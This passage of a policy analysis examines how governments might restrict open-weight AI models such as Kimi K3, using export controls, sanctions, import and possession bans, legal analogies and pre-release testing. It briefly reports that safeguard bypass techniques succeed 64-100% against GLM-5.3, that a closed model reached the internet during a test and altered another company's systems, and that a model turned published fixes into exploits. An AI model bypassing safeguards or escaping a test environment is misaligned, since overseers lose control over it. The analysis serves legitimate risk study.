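Since then, Washington has mostly acted on chips. In August the White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary review framework. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests this may be a sign that the administration wants more American open-weight models. The companies the administration blacklisted in November were chip buyers, and Moonshot was not among them.

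### What Beijing might stop

The Chinese government has more direct power over Moonshot than Washington does, because it can prevent a release. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. That month President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development, but also for AI that remains secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Beijing could have stopped Moonshot from releasing K3, so it evidently did not consider the model too dangerous to release.

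Cyberattacks seem the most likely reason for Beijing to change its mind. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open-weight models, because China already monitors its internet closely. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China may decide, as the US did, that models with hacking and biology abilities like those of Mythos are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

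On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of export restrictions. Exporters would be barred from sending 14 of them abroad and would need permission for the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the prohibitions would include core technologies of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data. The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

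The draft does not cover foreigners' access to Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company might therefore need permission to publish a new model's weights, but not to sell online access to the model, which the company could later cut off.

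Under the draft, Moonshot would probably need a licence before publishing a successor to K3 that contained restricted technology for finding vulnerabilities. If the ministry refused, the weights would stay on Moonshot's computers. If it granted the licence and later regretted the decision, the export rules would no longer help, because the weights would already be public.

The ministries took comments until 15 November, and companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement. The draft hasn't stopped open releases. TechNode reported that Moonshot had published the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 5 November. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as Beijing making clear that it could cut off the supply, not as Beijing doing so.

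The table below shows what each government could do about K3 and its successors.

| Measure | What it could stop | Effect on copies of K3 already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Putting Moonshot on the US Entity List | Legal supplies of American chips and other controlled technology to Moonshot | None |
| Blacklisting foreign cloud companies | New chips for those companies | None at first; less capacity later if old chips wear out |
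| US Treasury sanctions on Moonshot | Most American business with Moonshot | Some American hosts might stop offering the model |
| China's draft export rules | New releases that contain restricted technology | None |

Sanctions would have the largest effect on existing copies, because they would normally bar a large American host from signing or paying for the agreement it needs with Moonshot. Companies that don't need an agreement could keep running the model, although their lawyers might still tell them to stop.

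### A ban on importing Chinese AI

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. Anyone who deliberately broke the ban could face the penalties in US export law, of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Congress has not passed the bill, which will otherwise lapse in January 2027.

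An American who downloaded K3 from a Chinese website would probably be importing it. The ban has no revenue test, so it would apply to a hobbyist as well as a cloud company. That makes it much broader than the AI Kill Switch Act.

However, an import ban applies only when a file enters the country. The Constitution prevents Congress from punishing people for downloads that were legal at the time, so the bill could not punish people who already had K3 for downloading it. Those people could also give copies to other Americans without importing anything, unless Congress banned sharing the model within the United States. A ban would work better on a new model, but only until the first copy entered the country. Customs officers can't inspect downloads, and people abroad could post the file under another name.

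Large companies would probably obey anyway, since few directors would risk prison to use a cheaper model. But many would struggle to tell what the ban covered. Hugging Face found that most of the largest open-weight models released in the United States in early 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. If an American company retrained a Chinese model, it is unclear whether its customers would be using Chinese or American technology. An importer would need to know the model's history, which its developer might not disclose.

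A narrower ban on use can work well where the government owns the computers. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. A state can block the app on its devices, check which programs are on an employee's work laptop and discipline anyone who ignores the ban. It can't do this on a private citizen's computer without a legal reason to search it.

### The UK offence of possessing an image generator

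The United Kingdom has gone further with one narrow group of models. Its Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would make it a crime to possess, make, adapt or supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The House of Commons approved the bill in June 2025 and sent it to the House of Lords. Ministers usually choose when a new offence like this takes effect, which can be months after the bill becomes law.

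Unlike an import ban, a possession offence can apply to copies that people downloaded years earlier. The law punishes people for still having the model after the offence takes effect, not for the old download, so anyone with a copy has a reason to delete it.

This offence should be easier to enforce than most possession bans because it covers only models that someone has made or adapted to produce abuse images. Many other image models can produce such images if someone misuses them, but the offence doesn't cover those models. A designer can therefore keep an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, while a person who retrains that model on abuse images has to delete the retrained version.

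Wrongdoing is also easy to identify, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to own such a model. Courts would not have to weigh its dangers against its usefulness to hospitals or software companies. The main exception is testing. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved organisations check whether ordinary models can produce these images, because testers could otherwise break the law.

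Detection is harder, but the police can start from existing investigations. Possessing the images is already a crime, and officers investigating it often seize phones and computers. They may find the model on the same machine, along with its outputs and the pictures used to retrain it. The offence would then let prosecutors add a charge for the model, or act against someone who had the model but had deleted the images. It would be much less effective against a careful person who never shared anything.

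### Would a possession ban work for K3?

A general-purpose model meets none of these conditions well. The same weights that help an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's software also help the hospital fix it. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to investigate the July attack. According to Uren, it helped the company analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If possessing GLM-5.2 had been a crime, Hugging Face would have had to break the law or investigate more slowly.

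Most owners would also give the police no reason to suspect them. Suppose 10,000 people in a country have K3 on their own or rented machines, and ten of them plan to use it for a serious crime. If the police can search 100 of the 10,000 each year and have no other information, they will find on average:

100 × (10 ÷ 10,000) = 0.1 dangerous owners a year

At that rate, finding one would take about ten years. The numbers are invented, but they show why a ban would depend on tips and other evidence rather than searches. Police with a good tip about a planned attack could often investigate it without a possession ban.

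A ban could still reduce the number of copies. Banks, universities and cloud companies would delete theirs, and fewer people would have the skills to help a beginner run the model. The government might accept the drawbacks of a ban if a model gave ordinary people a reliable way to make a virus that could kill millions. But like a withdrawal, the ban would mostly stop law-abiding users, including those who might have used the model to develop a defence against the virus.

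The British approach suggests a more practical law. A legislature could ban only the versions of K3 that someone had adapted to help make biological weapons. This would not affect most businesses, and a hub or host would have a clear reason to remove such a version when it found one. The prosecutor would need evidence of the version's purpose, such as the text used to retrain it or the way its owner advertised it.

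This narrower law would not cover someone who misused the original K3 without changing it. It could also cover safety researchers, who sometimes retrain a model to be as dangerous as possible so they can measure the risk, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Lawmakers could protect that work by licensing laboratories to do it, on the condition that the laboratories keep the retrained weights private.

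## What happened when governments tried to withdraw other published files and code?

The US government has tried to withdraw published designs for 3D-printable guns, require licenses to publish encryption programs, and stop people from using Tornado Cash, a program that even its authors could not alter. Each attempt changed what law-abiding authors and companies did, but none made the file or program unavailable.

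### Printable guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that promotes access to guns, began posting files for gun parts in 2012. In early May 2013 it added the Liberator, a 3D-printable single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded the plans 100,000 times in two days, according to a Forbes story cited in NHPR's *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* (2013). Most were in the United States, followed by Spain, Brazil, Germany and the UK, according to Trusted Reviews' *3D-printed gun hits 100,000 downloads*.

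On 8 May the State Department wrote to ask Defense Distributed to remove the files. According to *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the department reasoned that posting a weapon design where foreigners could download it counted as an export, so the organisation needed approval first. A dissenting judge noted that in nearly forty years of these export controls, the department had never taken action over files posted on the internet.

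Cody Wilson, who ran Defense Distributed, promised to take the files off its servers. But he said that removing all such data from public access "might be an impossible standard", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. Users had already uploaded copies to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, where they were still available in 2016. Americans could also legally keep the files and make the gun for their own use, because the department was only restricting exports.

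The letter had more effect on files that Defense Distributed had not yet published. The organisation held back new designs, including instructions for making part of a rifle on a computer-controlled milling machine. A deliberate violation could have brought a fine of more than $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The department took about two years to rule on the files it had asked about, and it refused to exempt most of them.

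Defense Distributed sued and asked the courts to let it publish while the case continued. In 2016 two of the three appeals judges refused. They reasoned that the organisation would lose its rights only temporarily if they wrongly kept the files offline, but that files wrongly published "would never go away". The dissenting judge pointed out that many of the gun files were already published, and the majority replied that most of the potential harm lay in the files that were not. A court could use the majority's argument to delay the release of a dangerous model's weights, but the argument would be much weaker once the weights were published.

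The federal government then changed its position and, in an April 2018 settlement, agreed to let Defense Distributed publish the files and to remove them from the State Department's list of controlled weapons. The Western District of Washington's *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2020) describes the lawsuits that followed. Eight states challenged the settlement's first step, and a judge later found that the State Department had acted arbitrarily and not followed the proper procedure. In January 2020 the government issued final rules moving control of the files to the Commerce Department, and a larger group of states sued again.

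The states lost that case in April 2021, when the Ninth Circuit held in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the change under the usual law on agency decisions. Commerce took over the files on 26 May, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), eight years after the original letter.

Commerce had first planned to apply its ordinary exemption for published information, which would have covered the gun files completely. After members of the public objected, it added the exception for files that someone can load straight into a machine. The states still called the resulting rule ineffective. The rule in eCFR gives two ready-to-use file formats as examples, and Defense Distributed describes some of its design files as not ready for a printer. Defense Distributed could argue that the exception doesn't cover those files, even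 though converting one may take little work. If Commerce wrote a similar exception for model weights, it would need to include files that users have to decompress or convert before running them.

New Jersey tried to restrict distribution within its own borders. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action, and in November the legislature made it a crime to give computer files for making guns to anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's licence. According to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the organisation responded by taking the files off its website and mailing them to customers on USB drives. Since 2020 it has supplied them online again, but it screens visitors to exclude people abroad and unlicensed people in New Jersey. The threat of prosecution therefore led it to restrict who could download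 the files, although customers elsewhere can still send them to people in New Jersey.

### Encryption source code

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Americans needed a licence to export it, and officials treated posting it online as export. These rules mostly affected authors before publication. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Both sued to challenge the licence requirement.

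The government had little success restricting software that had already spread. Philip Zimmermann released PGP, an email encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then closed the case in 1996 without charges. The export rules also treated paper differently from computer files. Officials told Junger that he could export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but might need a licence to export the same chapter electronically. PGP's supporters printed its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Nobody could do this with Kimi K3, because its weights would fill about a billion pages at 3,000 characters a page.

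The rules had more effect on companies. Netscape, for example, sold a browser with weaker encryption abroad than at home. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, who could write strong encryption from published mathematics.

The courts sympathized with the professors but never finally struck down the rules. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in 1999, according to the Third Circuit, which reviewed both cases in 2026. The majority found that cryptographers used source code, the version of a program that people can read, to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. It took no position on object code, the version a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

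In Junger's case, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects all source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court sent the case back to a lower court to weigh the export rules against Junger's rights, without deciding whether the rules were valid.

By then the government had already conceded most of the dispute. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control, though exporters still needed licences. In January 2000 Commerce let authors post encryption source code without a licence if they emailed the government a copy or the web address. It dropped the email requirement for most programs in 2021.

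The government had strong economic reasons to relax its rules on encryption, which online shops and banks needed. It might face similar pressure to relax rules on a model that businesses relied on, but it would be less likely to do so for a model that helped amateurs make a virus.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash was harder to control because its main programs needed no one to run them. They are on Ethereum, a network of independent computers that keep a shared public record of payments in a currency called ether. Anyone can see which addresses sent and received each payment, so anyone who links an address to a person can trace that person's other payments.

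The Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) explains how Tornado Cash makes payments harder to trace. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a shared pool and receives a password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different address. If only one person has used the pool, an observer can easily match the withdrawal to the deposit. If five people have each deposited 100 ether, the observer has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly, and with thousands of users a guess is nearly useless.

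The developers uploaded the first programs in 2019 and could at first change the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, which permanently prevented anyone from changing at least 20 programs, including the pools. The developers could then no longer shut down the pools, even if a court ordered them to.

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control imposed sanctions on the Tornado Cash website and 37 of its programs, including those that nobody could alter or switch off. Its main concern was North Korea, whose hackers had stolen nearly $1 billion in cryptocurrency. In 2021 more than 65% of the country's stolen cryptocurrency went through mixers, as services like Tornado Cash are known, up from 21% in 2019. Because the Treasury could not shut down the unalterable programs, its order in effect targeted users by making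 it illegal for Americans to deal with Tornado Cash.

Soon the website went offline, GitHub removed the source code and suspended developers' accounts, and some companies that process Ethereum transactions refused to handle the pools' transfers. Use of the pools fell sharply, but they kept working for anyone who reached them another way. In September the Treasury clarified that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the source code, and GitHub restored it.

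The fall in use made Tornado Cash less effective for everyone, including people with lawful reasons for secrecy, because each user had fewer others to hide among. Tyler Almeida had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would target him if they could trace the money. He and five other users sued.

The plaintiffs who challenged the US Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash won in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the president block property in which foreigners have an interest. The judges held that Tornado Cash's unalterable programs were not property because nobody could own them or prevent others from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). The judges suggested that Congress might want to update the law, which dates from the 1970s. The ruling did not cover programs that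 someone could still alter, but the Treasury lifted all the Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

Prosecutors have had more success against the developers. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev within days of the sanctions, and a court there sentenced him to more than five years in prison in 2024. In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. That charge carries a maximum sentence of five years, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The judge has set a retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027, and as of August 2026 she had not decided whether to acquit Storm of the licensing charge, according to The Block's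 *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

Storm could not stop the pools, but Tornado Cash also had parts that people could control. Third parties called relayers paid users' transaction fees in return for a share of the withdrawal. Most relayers also paid a fee through a program that could be changed, and that program passed the fee to some holders of Tornado Cash's token. Prosecutors say Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after the sanctions, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

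The charge against Storm concerns running a business rather than publishing code, so the DeFi Education Fund seems to exaggerate in warning that upholding his conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. But Storm denies running such a business, since he never held users' money. If the conviction is upheld, the developer of an open-weight model would have more reason to close its own paid service as soon as the government ordered it to.

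### How a model differs from a gun file or a mixer

A government's chances of controlling a published file depend partly on how easily others could make a substitute, and partly on what people need in order to use it.

| What was published | What it takes to make a substitute | What a user needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberator file | A small group of designers | A 3D printer | Each printer's owner |
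| Encryption program | One skilled programmer | An ordinary computer | Each computer's owner |
| Tornado Cash pools | A few developers and a large crowd of users | Some ether and an internet connection | Nobody |
| Kimi K3's weights | A large data centre and many specialists | Two expensive servers for the full version | Whoever runs each copy |

An order before publication should work better for a frontier model than it did for encryption, because few organisations can train a model like K3, while a foreign programmer could write an encryption program in a few weeks. If the government had kept K3's weights private, it would have delayed the spread of its capabilities at least until another developer caught up. That might take only a few months, because several companies are close to the frontier.

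After publication, the government can still send an order to the hosts that run K3, whereas the pools had no host. Running K3 on Ethereum to avoid such an order isn't realistic, because thousands of computers would repeat every calculation, making it enormously expensive. But a capable model that fits on a laptop would not need a host, so it would be about as hard to withdraw as the Liberator file.

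In another respect, model weights are harder to deal with than a mixer. Driving away most of Tornado Cash's users made it less useful to the hackers who remained. K3 gives the same answers however many people run it, so an attacker loses nothing when banks and universities delete their copies.

The Tornado Cash ruling would give limited help to a company hosting K3. A host owns its servers and can refuse customers, whereas nobody could refuse users of the pools. Moonshot also has a licence and commercial agreements that the Treasury could treat as property. But the same sanctions law prevents the president from restricting the import or export of "informational materials", such as books and films. Moonshot or its hosts could argue that weights also qualify, and a court would then have to decide whether to treat a model more like a book or a machine.

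### Are model weights speech?

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. That decision was about a model's output, and a court could reach a different conclusion about its weights.

The test in the Third Circuit's gun-file ruling of 12 February 2026 would be easy to apply to AI models, though the ruling doesn't discuss them. The judges held that the First Amendment can protect code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. A court must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. The judges rejected the argument that all code is speech because it contains information, noting that courts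 have treated aeronautical charts as products even though they are full of information.

Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files did or expressed, and it declined a chance to add those details. A developer with better evidence could therefore still win. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code.

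K3's weights look mostly functional under this test, because nobody can read the numbers like source code and most people download them to run the model. Junger's victory would not help much, because it concerned source code. A university that published a small model with a paper, so that other researchers could examine how the model represents ideas, would have a stronger case. Moonshot could say that researchers study K3 too, but a court might still let the government restrict its supply to everyone else. As a foreign company operating abroad, Moonshot probably has no First Amendment rights, so an American host or researcher would be better placed to sue.

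Even if weights count as speech, the government could still win in court. In 2001 the Second Circuit decided the case of a defendant who had posted online a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges treated the code as speech between programmers but upheld the law against distributing it because the law targeted what the program did. Congress could defend a limit on dangerous weights in the same way. A requirement to get a licence before publishing would be harder to defend, because US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to speak.

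Other judges may not follow the Third Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. The court refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code that also shows other signs of expression. A broad ruling for Defense Distributed would make it harder to restrict the publication of weights.

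An order to stop running a model would probably survive such a ruling more easily. In the DVD case, the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment never protects a programmer's instructions to a computer, as opposed to code that one programmer shares with another. A host could still argue that the order kept its customers from receiving the model's answers. The government could reply that it was stopping a machine, and that anyone could still publish, study and discuss the weights.

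## Should the law regulate the weights, the services or the uses?

An order to stop running a model regulates a service, while a ban on publishing its weights regulates an artifact. A service works only while its provider keeps running it, but an artifact still works without its maker after being handed over. Lawmakers can instead regulate uses, by punishing people who do harm with a model.

### One chance to act, or many

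The state can regulate a service for as long as it runs, but it can control published weights only at the moment of release. In June 2026 Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off, add a classifier and switch the model on again, because every request still went through its computers.

Artifacts and services overlap, because an open-weight model that a hosting provider runs is both. A customer who uses Kimi K3 through Fireworks is using a service, and Fireworks can end her access. If she downloads the weights and runs them herself, she no longer needs Fireworks. A closed model can also become an artifact if a thief copies its weights.

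Asking who runs each copy is therefore more useful than asking whether the model is open or closed. A law that exempted every open-weight model would also exempt Fireworks, even though Fireworks could switch off its copy of K3 as easily as Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

### Testing or licensing before release

If the state has only one chance to act on a model, it should find out beforehand whether the model is dangerous. MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that a developer should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it plans to publish the weights. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the next version's weights, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that decision to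 excuse Meta from the same tests.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a similar view. He wrote in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are a public good. But he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in June he endorsed tests like those for new medicines, with the government able to block unsafe releases.

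The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover fewer developers than "all sufficiently capable models" suggests. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer in the earlier $800 million example earned $80 million and spent $150 million on computing power, so it could probably publish its model without a test. Anthropic says adding a capability threshold may make sense over time, which could cover this developer.

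Opponents say such tests are pointless, because a criminal can strip out a published model's safeguards in minutes and use a version that nobody tested. MacCarthy answers that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too. They can, but the provider of a closed model can repair it afterwards. A better answer is for testers to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the findings contributed to the company's decision to publish the model.

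A foreign developer could ignore an American test. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the US market, but a developer that gives its weights away has less to lose there than one that sells subscriptions. The condition would work mainly through American hosts, who would have to drop an untested model. China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the process by the end of 2025, which suggests that advance review doesn't have to stop a fast-moving industry.

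A licensing requirement would face the free-speech objections that US courts raise to rules requiring permission to speak. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) classify a restriction on open release as such a rule, though they doubt that the First Amendment protects weights. A duty to test models and report the results would be easier to defend, but it couldn't stop a release.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies would gain from tougher scrutiny of their open rivals, and that critics such as David Sacks have attacked the companies' warnings for this reason. Two days after the article, OpenAI signed an industry letter in favour of open weights, but Anthropic did not. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to have somebody independent design the tests, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

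### Regulating the companies that run models

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that governments should regulate access to models, not the weights themselves. Companies that provide access can often prevent misuse at the lowest cost, because they see who opens an account, how that person pays and the pattern of their requests. Stout also thinks service rules are the most likely to survive in court. Judges have already used the sanctions law's exemption for informational materials to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

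Stout is mostly concerned with closed companies that fail to stop rivals from distilling their models, but his argument also suits a host running somebody else's weights. His own evidence shows how hard the job can be. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On average, that is:

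16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges per account

A company would probably not notice one account with 667 exchanges, so it has to look for connections between accounts. A host with a small staff may find that difficult, and a customer who spreads requests across several hosts would be even harder to detect.

Lawmakers could also regulate deployers, the companies that use a model in their own products or operations. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which can let it access files or run code. A deployer controls that software even when it downloaded the weights from a stranger. The law could require deployers to limit what an AI agent may do and to run risky tasks in an isolated environment. This would help most against accidents, since criminals would ignore the rule.

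The most dangerous users can leave a supervised host and run the model themselves, although a model the size of K3 still needs expensive hardware. Supervision also reduces privacy for honest customers, some of whom choose an open-weight model so that nobody else sees their data. A host can't look for suspicious patterns over several weeks if it has promised to keep no logs, which is another reason to limit monitoring duties to the most capable models.

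### Punishing harm and leaving publication free

Well over 100 companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter that Microsoft published in July. They concede that open weights carry real risks, but say prohibition is the wrong response and call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Breaking into a hospital's computers, for example, is already a crime, whichever model the attacker uses. The letter's approach would leave researchers and businesses free to use the same weights for other purposes.

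Haiman Wong of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes federal guidelines on open-source AI and a liability shield for publishers, as described in the institute's *R Street report calls for federal guidelines, liability shield*. A shield would encourage more companies to publish, but it would also weaken any incentive that liability for release gives them to test carefully, unless they had to follow the guidelines to qualify.

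The Manhattan Institute's proposed "safe harbor" would protect companies from antitrust claims, not from claims over misuse. In return, companies would have to release open-weight models regularly and have them independently evaluated before release. The proposal is meant to give people who build on open weights a predictable American alternative, because American companies now publish such models irregularly.

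Punishment after the fact works badly if the offender is abroad or unknown, and it cannot undo a mass killing. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander nevertheless thinks it is reasonable to wait. He predicts that governments will refuse to act before a disaster and then act forcefully after the first small one. AI-assisted hacking might cause billions of dollars in damage, but he expects a ban long before it destroys the internet. He also expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would provide a warning.

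Alexander acknowledges that such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no small attack before a very large one. His argument is also weaker for open weights, because a ban after the first disaster would stop the next release, but the model the attackers used would already be on thousands of computers. Waiting is much safer with a service, because the government can still switch it off. If the government waits to regulate open weights, it has to be confident that it can tolerate whatever developers publish before the first disaster.

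### Accepting the spread and strengthening defences

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from people who would misuse them, and he agrees.

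If that is right, the best use of a capable model is to find and fix flaws before attackers do. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, writes that engineers fixed 271 flaws in a single release of the Firefox browser after Mythos Preview found them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that Anthropic published, reports that the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

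Finding flaws is easier than fixing them. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97, or about 6%. Even a completed fix can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 and six recent versions of Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for its fixes before it sends them to users. With $1,000 of computing power, the model could work out the flaw from the published fix and build an attack that only required the victim to visit a web page.

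A browser maker can respond by sending out fixes sooner, but a factory that can stop its machines for updates only twice a year has much less room to improve. Software fixes do nothing against a biological weapon. Defending against one requires vaccines, disease monitoring and protective equipment that take years to prepare. Stronger defences are worth having under any law, but they justify unrestricted publication of weights only where defenders can keep up.

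Hedlin would add safer open-weight models to the list of defences. He compares American research on safeguards to the nuclear safety technology that the United States shared with the Soviet Union, since China could use the same methods in its own releases. Safer releases would reduce the danger from new models even if no one could recall old ones.

### What an open model adds to existing dangers

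Much of the dispute depends on what a model is compared with. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended considering marginal risk, which is the danger that publishing a model's weights adds to the danger already posed by closed models and other technology. A model that repeats instructions from a library book adds very little. The R Street Institute makes this point about open AI in general, noting that books, magazines and online videos have long described how to build dangerous weapons.

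OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss-120b with existing open models followed the same reasoning. Such a comparison is sensible for one release, but it can mislead over many. If each new model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the last, each developer can say that it has added little. After ten releases the increase is:

1.05^10 − 1 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest rival.

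The comparison also has to include safeguards, because an open-weight model with the same abilities as a closed one can still add danger if it is easier to misuse. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, which is reason for some caution about the exact figures, but one would expect a difference in this direction.

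In July 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify either restricting open-weight models or permanently ruling out restrictions. It advised the government to monitor these models, measure how far they trailed closed models, and prepare to act if the risks grew. It also warned that evidence that a capability is dangerous might appear only after someone had released a model with it.

Since then, the US government has begun testing open-weight models itself, and the models have become much more capable. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The two bodies published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the model's weights. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks by itself, about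 five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The US government is now doing the monitoring that NTIA recommended, but it still has no settled power to act on a bad result before the weights are public.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI matched open-weight models with closed models that had performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

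The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 needed only general technical knowledge, and eight needed the skills of someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. One of them imitates a company with about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The ranges also had no human defenders.

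Later results are broadly similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from several cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports its October comparison. On 8 December, AISI published results for K3's successor in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Source and test | Open-weight model | Closest closed models | Gap |
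|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
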